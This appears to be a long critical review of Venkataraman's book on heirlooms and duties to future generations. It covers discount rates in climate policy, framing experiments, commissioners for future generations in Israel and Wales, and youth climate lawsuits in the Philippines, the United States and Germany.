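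Ostrom noticed that the people in her cases expected their children and grandchildren to inherit their land, and so gave the future unusual weight. She did not include this concern for descendants among the eight features, but in Baja, as in her cases, it and the rules probably support each other. A father has more reason to throw back a breeding lobster if he is confident that his son, and not a poacher, will catch its young.

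### A shrine, a forest and some stones

Lobsters replace themselves if fishermen leave enough of them in the water, but people have to replace a wooden building. Venkataraman uses the Ise Shrine in Japan, which tradition dates to 4 BCE, to show how a ritual can make them do so. For more than a thousand years, carpenters have put up an exact copy beside the existing shrine every 20 years. They then take the old one down and send its timber to other shrines.

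The interval is short enough for a carpenter to work on one rebuilding as an apprentice and the next as a master, so carpenters pass the craft on directly. A fixed date also makes neglect obvious. Rebuilding also requires large cypress trees, and in 1923 the shrine began planting its own under a plan that runs for about two centuries. Ceremonies for the next rebuilding, due in 2033, began in 2025.

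Civil wars interrupted even this custom for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and it resumed only after nuns raised funds and the warlords Nobunaga and Hideyoshi contributed. Ise also does not fit her definition well, because she says that each generation should be free to adapt an heirloom, while the carpenters at Ise are supposed to change nothing.

Her Italian example is the Bosco che Suona, or "forest that sounds", an Alpine forest where Antonio Stradivari is said to have chosen spruce for his violins. Instrument makers still prize the wood. They fell selected trees, which lets light reach the saplings, and their demand has protected the forest from clear-cutting and neglect. She calls the forest an object that people don't readily exchange for money, but the makers pay for the wood, which gives the forest's owners a commercial reason to look after it. Careful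 stewardship could not protect the forest from Storm Vaia, which flattened millions of trees across north-eastern Italy in October 2018, many of them in this forest. Bark beetles have killed more since.

Japanese communities have put up hundreds of tsunami stones to mark past disasters, but Venkataraman writes that people heeded only two of them generations later. The best-known success is at Aneyoshi, a hamlet that tsunamis all but wiped out in 1896 and again in 1933. The survivors moved uphill and set up a stone carved with an instruction to build no homes below it. In 2011 the water stopped about 100 metres short of the stone. At Murohama, farther south, villagers had passed down a story for about a thousand years that their ancestors fled to the nearest hill and drowned when two waves met there, so in 2011 the villagers climbed a different hill.

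Venkataraman points out that both successes were in small villages, where people retold the story and schools taught it. The content of the warnings probably mattered too. Villagers at Aneyoshi knew where not to build, and those at Murohama knew which hill to avoid. Many other stones simply commemorate the dead, and the bands on Mattapoisett's utility poles give no instructions. Convenience also weakened the stones' effect. After 1896, survivors in many places moved to high ground, then drifted back to be near their boats. Two villages, chosen because they survived, are too few to show which of these factors made the difference.

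### What larger societies can do

Venkataraman notes that nearly all her examples come from communities that are small or whose culture has changed little. In a large democracy, people have different histories and interests, and markets and technology keep changing how they live. She finds it hard to imagine shared heirlooms emerging there often. Even if one group looks after a resource, others may deplete it.

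Venkataraman proposes that laws and long-lived institutions do what custom does in a village. She cites the US National Park Service and UNESCO's World Heritage Centre, and thinks universities, libraries and places of worship can help. Some legal scholars would go further and place natural resources in a trust for later generations.

Her two official examples differ a good deal in strength. Congress protects national parks by statute, so a developer can't simply buy one. UNESCO can do little more than remove a site from its list, as it did with Dresden's Elbe valley in 2009 because the city was building a four-lane bridge there. But parks still need rangers, and the National Parks Conservation Association, an advocacy group, estimated in July 2025 that the Park Service had lost nearly a quarter of its permanent staff since January. It is also open to question whose heirlooms the parks are,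 because the American government drove Native peoples out of several of them, including Yellowstone.

### Putting a price on the next century

The largest heirlooms Venkataraman has in mind are the atmosphere and the oceans. She wants people to think of climate policy as stewardship rather than as a way to avoid economic loss. She would also spend far more on research into clean energy, transport and cities, and perhaps into ways of cooling the planet, so that later generations have the knowledge if they need it. She wants institutions to replace social discounting, which she calls antiquated, with her tools for imaginative empathy.

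Social discounting converts a future cost into a present value by the formula PV = C/(1+r)^t, where C is the cost, r the annual rate and t the number of years. The table shows the present value of $1 million of future damage.

| Rate | Damage in 30 years | Damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $552,000 | $138,000 |
| 3% | $412,000 | $52,000 |
| 7% | $131,000 | $1,150 |

Discounting at 2 per cent instead of 7 makes a benefit 30 years away worth about four times as much today, and a benefit a century away worth 120 times as much. A government that uses 7 per cent should refuse to spend even $2,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage a hundred years from now.

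Circular A-4 currently requires American agencies to use the two higher rates, 3 and 7 per cent, when they assess regulations, according to *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a set of federal instructions on deregulation. The 3 per cent rate represents people's preference for having things sooner, and the 7 per cent rate represents the average pre-tax return on private capital, as the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains. In 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a rate of 2 per cent, which fell to 1.1 per cent for effects more than 140 years away, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In February 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the 2023 version of the circular and reinstated the 2003 one, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. The 2003 version also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate if a rule has important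 effects on later generations.

In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), also restored the 1992 guidance on federal programmes, which uses a standard rate of 7 per cent. His *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) still lists a rate of 2.0 per cent for leasing decisions and comparisons of cost-effectiveness, but he states that this rate does not apply to regulation or public investment.

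These choices affect how much climate damage the government counts. The official estimate of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide was $7 or less in Trump's first term and $190 under Biden. The Cato Institute's *How Should We Value Future* attributes much of the difference to the discount rate. The estimates also differ because the lower one counted only damage within the United States.

### The case for discounting

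Economists have a better case for discounting than its critics often allow, partly because money can earn a return. At 7 per cent, $1,150 would grow to about $1 million in a century, so a country that spent more than $1,150 to prevent $1 million of damage then could have made its descendants richer by investing the money instead. That works only if somebody invests the money and nobody spends it for a hundred years. Venkataraman's education fund is an attempt to do this, though its income goes to students along the way.

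The other argument is that later generations will probably be richer. A set of economics teaching notes, *Should I care about my grandchildren's future*, explains it with the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg. δ is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less merely because they live later, g is the growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone who cares equally about every generation sets δ at zero, but if η is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, r is still 2 per cent.

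Simpson (2024) notes in *Review of Discounting the Future* that, by the same reasoning, a dollar could be worth more to our descendants than to us if climate change impoverished them. If consumption shrank by 1 per cent a year, with δ at zero and η at 1, the discount rate would be minus 1 per cent, and the $1 million of damage in a hundred years would count as about $2.7 million today.

Frank Ramsey, the mathematician behind the equation, would have agreed with part of Venkataraman's complaint. In 1928 he called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments, and blamed the practice on "weakness of the imagination". But her complaint has little force against the growth term, which even a devoted ancestor could accept. The philosopher Christian Tarsney makes a better objection in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change*, arguing that the assumptions behind the growth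 argument don't apply to the most important long-term costs of climate change. For example, a richer society can't replace people killed in a flood the way it may easily replace a flooded road.

Thinking about heirlooms could lead people back to discounting future welfare. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen considers whether weakening family ties might justify such discounting. If concern for a descendant halved with each thirty-year generation, it would fall by about 2.3 per cent a year. Venkataraman partly avoids this problem because she wants people to look beyond their own families, but then the example of the family instrument can't be her whole argument.

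### Choosing between heirlooms

Suppose a coastal county has $10 million to spend. A sea wall would prevent $30 million of damage in 50 years, and restoring a marsh would prevent $100 million of damage in 150 years. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the wall is worth $11.1 million today and the marsh $5.1 million. At 1 per cent, the wall is worth $18.2 million and the marsh $22.5 million. A councillor who regards both the town and the marsh as heirlooms still doesn't know which to fund. A rate of zero is also a problem, because a project that saved one dollar a year for ever would then justify any finite cost.

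The heirloom idea therefore can't rank projects by itself, but it can rule some out beforehand. A county could forbid any project that would exhaust its aquifer, even if the benefits exceeded the costs, and then use a discount rate to choose among the rest. Venkataraman's position allows this, since she accepts that only the most important resources can be heirlooms and that society would still need ways to understand costs and benefits. Economists can also give more weight to nature's future value without abandoning discounting. Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson showed in 2008 that if nature becomes scarcer while other goods become more plentiful, its value relative to those goods should rise, which can offset much of the discount.

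### Whether a better frame wins people over

All this assumes that people will respond to a different way of seeing the climate. Venkataraman's evidence is Paul Bain's finding that even climate change deniers respond to the promise of a kinder or more advanced society. In *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers* (2012), Bain and colleagues first surveyed 155 deniers. Those who expected climate action to bring such a society were more willing to act in environmentally friendly ways. The survey couldn't show whether the expectation or the willingness came first, so the researchers ran an experiment with 347 people. Messages promising either benefit produced stronger intentions to act than a message about the risks of climate change.

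Later results have been less encouraging. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath ran two experiments with 1,664 Americans in total for *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). They randomly assigned people to read about climate risks, economic benefits, stronger communities or better health, and deliberately made parts of the design very similar to Bain's. They found no robust effect on support for climate policy or willingness to act, either in the whole sample or among sceptics.

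Framing may still have some effect on attitudes. An experiment in several countries, *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support for climate policies* (2022), found that positive messages and messages about health raised support among people unconcerned about climate change. In the largest recent test, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), Voelkel and colleagues tried the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little by party. None increased donations to environmental causes.

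A 2015 study closer to Venkataraman's own idea did find an effect on giving. Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber reported that Americans who had written about how they wanted future generations to remember them pledged more of a possible bonus to an environmental charity. The sample was only about three hundred people, and they made the pledge minutes after writing.

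## Commissioners, committees and lawsuits that speak for future people

Letters to grandchildren and better-framed messages work only on people who are willing to be persuaded. Venkataraman also wants ways to bind decision-makers who aren't. She takes her two main legal ideas for doing this from American law professors.

### A duty and a trust

Intergenerational equity is the principle that each generation owes later ones fair access to natural and cultural resources. Edith Brown Weiss of Georgetown University developed it in *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1988). She argued that each generation should keep enough variety in nature and culture to give its successors choices, pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it, and give everyone fair access to the inheritance. A country that cut down its last old forest and left its descendants the money could still violate this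 principle, because they couldn't buy the forest back. Weiss wanted the United Nations to appoint a high commissioner for future generations.

Mary Wood of the University of Oregon would apply the law of trusts to resources such as forests and clean water. A trustee looks after property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee squanders it. Under Wood's proposal, every generation would be both trustee and beneficiary. People alive today could live off a fishery's annual growth but would have to leave the breeding stock to later generations. They would also have to share the catch fairly, since everyone alive is a beneficiary.

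American courts already have something similar in the public trust doctrine, under which the government holds certain resources for the public. *The public trust as an international solution to climate inaction* notes that citizens can enforce this duty. In their *Washington Post* column *A new tool in the fight to save the planet?*, Venkataraman and Shendruk (2023) trace the doctrine to the sixth-century emperor Justinian and report Wood's advice to use it to force emissions cuts. They concede that lawsuits may not be the best way to make policy, but think the fossil fuel industry has less influence over judges than over legislators. They add that policy on education, genetic engineering, nuclear waste and artificial intelligence might improve if courts recognised future people's rights, though they propose no rule for any of these areas.

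The doctrine's Roman pedigree is doubtful. Young (2021), in *The Public Trust Doctrine*, concludes that the ancient version was quite different from the American one. The law professor James Huffman, who opposes stretching the doctrine, notes that until well past the middle of the twentieth century it protected a right to navigate and fish on navigable waters. Judges can still extend an old rule. In August 2026 Michigan's Supreme Court relied on the doctrine when it sided with environmentalists over a pipeline, according to Science Friday's *The ancient Roman doctrine guiding modern environmental fights* (2026). But that pipeline crosses the Straits of Mackinac, which are navigable water, and applying the doctrine to the atmosphere would stretch it much further.

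### Five offices

People who haven't been born can't defend their own interests, so several countries have appointed someone to speak for them. The table compares five of the offices that Venkataraman cites.

| Office | Mandate | Powers | Independence | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations, 2001 | Review bills on subjects such as health, education and natural resources | Request information, give opinions, delay bills | Part of parliament | Parliament left the post empty after one term and later abolished it |
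| Finland: Committee for the Future, 1993 | Study long-term issues and answer the government's reports on the future | Hold hearings and publish reports; seldom handles bills | Consists of 17 sitting MPs | Permanent since 2000 |
| Hungary: parliamentary commissioner, 2008 | Protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment | Investigate complaints, demand documents, join court cases | Elected by two-thirds of parliament | A deputy ombudsman with weaker powers replaced the commissioner in 2012 |
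| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Promote sustainable development in public bodies | Advise, and review bodies that must reply but need not comply | Ministers appoint and fund the commissioner | Still in office |
| France: Council for the Rights of Future Generations, 1993 | Advise the government | Give opinions | Created by the president | Lapsed after its chairman, Jacques Cousteau, resigned in 1995 |

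Venkataraman also counts Germany among the countries that have had an ombudsman of this kind, but the German body is an advisory council of MPs, closer to the Finnish model.

### Israel: the power to delay

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, made Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, its commissioner for future generations. He could ask ministries for information and was entitled to time to comment on a bill before the vote. This delay gave him leverage, because a government that must pass its budget by a deadline may prefer to change a clause rather than wait for his opinion on it.

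It is hard to tell whether the commission changed any particular bill, because Shoham gave his views while committees were still working and their members had their own reasons to make amendments. The Knesset declined to replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006, so the commission had no commissioner to object to the bill that later abolished it.

Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and about interference in their work. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, also pointed to interference in evidence to a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. They cited Israel as a warning against overly powerful commissioners, according to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026). The commission was also unlucky that Tommy Lapid, who had proposed it, left politics in 2006 and that his former party lost all its seats that year.

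### Wales: the motorway that nobody built

The Welsh commissioner has far less power. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of later generations to meet theirs. Its biggest test was the M4 relief road, a 14-mile, six-lane motorway that the Welsh Government wanted to build across the Gwent Levels wetlands south of Newport. CIHT's *Newport relief road scrapped by Welsh Government* (2019) put the cost at £1.4 billion.

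Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, objected that the road conflicted with the Act. The government that had appointed her called this suggestion "wholly unwarranted" at a public inquiry (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). The planning inspector sided with the government. He accepted that the road would damage protected sites but found an "overwhelming need" for it on traffic grounds. In June 2019 the new first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road anyway, because of its cost and the environmental harm.

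In a statement as Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019), Howe welcomed the decision and repeated that the road was a short-term, twentieth-century solution. How much she contributed is uncertain. UK Human Rights Blog's *M4 Newport relief road scrapped* (2019) gives much of the credit to witnesses for the Gwent Wildlife Trust and other objectors, but the blog belongs to the chambers of some of the barristers who represented them. Drakeford might have rejected the road over its £1.4 billion cost even without the Act. The government also still disagreed with Howe about the law. Clark's *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* (2019) reported that weeks later she was arranging a meeting about "fundamental differences" in how the two sides read the Act.

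Official reviews since then have been lukewarm. In April 2025 the Auditor General found that the Act had changed some decisions but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", and that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit thought, according to Audit Wales. The Senedd committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, after hearing from nearly 350 citizens, few of whom knew much about the law. Howe's successor, Derek Walker, told the committee that Wales was not on track to meet the Act's seven goals. Future Generations Cymru's *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of respondents to a stakeholder survey had a positive impression of the commissioner's office, though this measures opinion of the office rather than the Act's effects.

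The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body and make recommendations. The body has to respond but can decline to act. Only Howe has used this power, twice, though she told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that threatening a review sometimes got results. Reviews cost extra money, which the office used to save up in reserves. New accounting rules prevent this, so the commissioner depends on ministers for money to investigate public bodies, including their own departments. The committee called this unacceptable. It asked the next government to consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner, and letting the commissioner take public bodies to court.

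Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said the Act's lack of legally enforceable rights was an "intentional policy choice". Some witnesses agreed, fearing that such rights would lead public bodies to stop cooperating and start protecting themselves. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member who had scrutinised the original bill, worried that they were already doing so. He warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer.

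### Protection and clout

Venkataraman thinks these offices need credible, steadfast people and insulation from political manoeuvring. In her essay for TED, she adds that they need "enough clout".

The leaders' credibility doesn't seem to have been the problem. Jacques Cousteau, the most famous ocean explorer in the world, led France's council, and it ended because he resigned on principle when President Chirac resumed nuclear tests in the Pacific. Israel's commissioner was a judge, and Hungary's was Sándor Fülöp, an experienced environmental lawyer.

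Protection mattered more, and it is hard to get from the people the office annoys. Hungary's two-thirds rule looked like a strong safeguard until 2010, when one alliance won two-thirds of the seats. The alliance then wrote a new constitution that merged the country's ombudsmen into one office.

Clout also makes an office harder to protect from abolition. Finland's committee has lasted more than thirty years, and its members are MPs who can't delay bills. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Finland's politics differ from Israel's in many ways. Still, Venkataraman wants these offices to have both clout and safety but doesn't explain how they could get both. The proposal to let the Welsh commissioner sue is a reasonable attempt, because a judge would then make the decision that angers the government, and a court would be harder to abolish than a commissioner's office.

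### Children in court

Claire Vlases was too young to vote when she and 15 other young people sued the state of Montana. She told KFF Health News that if she couldn't use the other two branches of government, the courts were a way for children to be heard.

Venkataraman's best-known example of such a case comes from the Philippines, where in 1993 the Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over timber licences on behalf of their own generation and those not yet born. The court only reversed a lower court's dismissal and sent the case back for trial. It did not cancel any licences, nor did it ban new ones, as Venkataraman mistakenly writes. Dante Gatmaytan recounts in *The Illusion of Intergenerational Equity* (2003) that the plaintiffs never pursued the case. The ruling is important for its holding on who may sue.

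A case from the Indian state of Goa produced more. In 2014 India's Supreme Court capped the state's iron ore production at 20 million tonnes a year and ordered that a tenth of the sale proceeds go into a permanent fund for later generations. Venkataraman mistakenly describes the case as a limit on coal mining. At $50 a tonne, a full year's quota would add $100 million to the fund. That is modest compensation for ore that can't be replaced, though part of the sale price covers mining and shipping.

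The American suit pending when she wrote was *Juliana v. United States*. According to *Where the Water Meets the Sky* (Kelly, 2019), the plaintiffs were aged nine to twenty-two, came from ten states, and accused the federal government of knowingly allowing emissions to rise. In January 2020 an appeals court threw the case out by two votes to one. The majority accepted that climate change was harming some of the plaintiffs, but held that judges had no power to order and supervise the national plan the plaintiffs wanted for phasing out fossil fuels. The plaintiffs narrowed their demands, and in June 2023 a trial judge let them continue. The appeals court ordered her to dismiss the case in May 2024, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in March 2025, ending the case after almost ten years without a trial.

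Vlases and her fellow plaintiffs had a better text to rely on, because Montana's constitution promises a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". They also had a narrower target, a provision that barred the state from considering climate impacts when it issued permits for energy projects. A judge struck it down in August 2023, as Selig (2023) reported in *Youths sued Montana over climate change and won. Why it matters*. Montana's Supreme Court upheld the ruling by six to one in December 2024. The state can therefore no longer forbid its agencies to consider emissions, but the agencies can consider them and still approve a mine. In 2025 the legislature passed laws that narrowed what agencies have to examine.

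The strongest example in support of Venkataraman's view came after her book, in 2021, when Germany's Constitutional Court held that the country's climate law left too much of the work of cutting emissions until after 2030, which would force harsh restrictions on the young people who had brought the case. Within months parliament raised its 2030 target from a 55 per cent cut in emissions to 65 per cent. But the court based its ruling on the future freedom of people already alive, and said that those not yet born have no fundamental rights in the present.

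International law has also moved toward protecting future people, but with less force. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states have a legal duty to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches this duty may owe reparations. The court treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting other rules. Its opinion is not binding, but the treaties it interprets bind the states that joined them, and national judges can cite it. The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, is a political promise that no court can enforce. In it, governments only took note of a plan for a special envoy, a lower-ranking version of the high commissioner Weiss had proposed 36 years earlier.

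### Who speaks, and for whom

Neither today's voters nor the future people a commissioner represents can vote the commissioner out of office. Defenders usually reply that democracies also rely on unelected judges and auditors, and that most commissioners for future generations leave the decision to politicians. This defence works well for Wales, where Howe objected to the motorway but Drakeford made the decision to cancel it. It is weaker for Israel, where the commissioner could delay the work of elected legislators.

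*Taking Responsibility for Tomorrow* (Tsai, 2023) describes another solution, proposed by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. Thompson would require governments to publish "posterity impact statements" justifying any harm their actions might do to future citizens' capacity for democracy. Living voters would stay in charge, and the representative would protect future people's ability to choose instead of guessing what they would choose.

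Guessing what future people want is itself a problem, since no one can ask them. Venkataraman answers that we know enough, because they will want to survive, will need natural and cultural resources to do so, and will look for beauty, love and community. That is enough to reject a proposal to poison an aquifer, but not to settle the M4 dispute, in which the inspector thought a motorway would serve traffic well into the future and Howe thought it would burden the people living then. Weiss's concern for keeping options open is more useful here, because a later government can still build the road if Wales was wrong to refuse it, but would struggle to restore the wetland if the road had been built.

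A commissioner's office can also end up serving interests other than those of future people. Venkataraman worries about special interests, and a government that appoints and pays the commissioner is an obvious one. Public bodies can adopt the commissioner's vocabulary and carry on as before, which the Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, calls "future-generations washing". Giving parliament control of the appointment and budget would help with the first problem. Wales has a fairly good remedy for the second in its Auditor General, who independently checks whether public bodies are applying the Act and has said that some aren't.

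### Seats for the young

Some of Venkataraman's proposals don't depend on constitutions or courts. She wants city councils and ministries to take on advisers who are too young to vote, and companies to name board members who represent future generations. She also suggests that churches, mosques, temples and synagogues group young and old together instead of separating them by age. The Shorenstein Center at Harvard lists her as a board member of CoGenerate, an American non-profit that also brings older and younger people together, in its case to work on social problems.

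In June 2024 Hawaii settled a lawsuit brought by young people over transport emissions, and agreed to set up a youth council to advise its transport department. Teenagers can say what they want, which removes some of the guesswork about their interests. But they are a poor substitute for people born in 2150, and may care more about rents and university fees than about nuclear waste.

Some evidence suggests that contact between generations changes minds. Danielle Lawson and colleagues reported in *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (2019) that parents in North Carolina became more worried about the climate when their children studied it at school, and that conservative parents changed the most. The researchers measured concern but did not track what the parents did about it.

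An experiment in Japan comes closer to the idea of a board member for the future. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues, in *Negotiating with the future* (2017), had students in groups of three choose between taking more money for themselves and leaving more for the groups that would play after them. Only 28 per cent of ordinary groups left more, compared with 60 per cent of groups in which one member was asked to speak for those who came later. The students were playing for small sums, and a real director would have to persuade colleagues whose bonuses depend on this year's profit.
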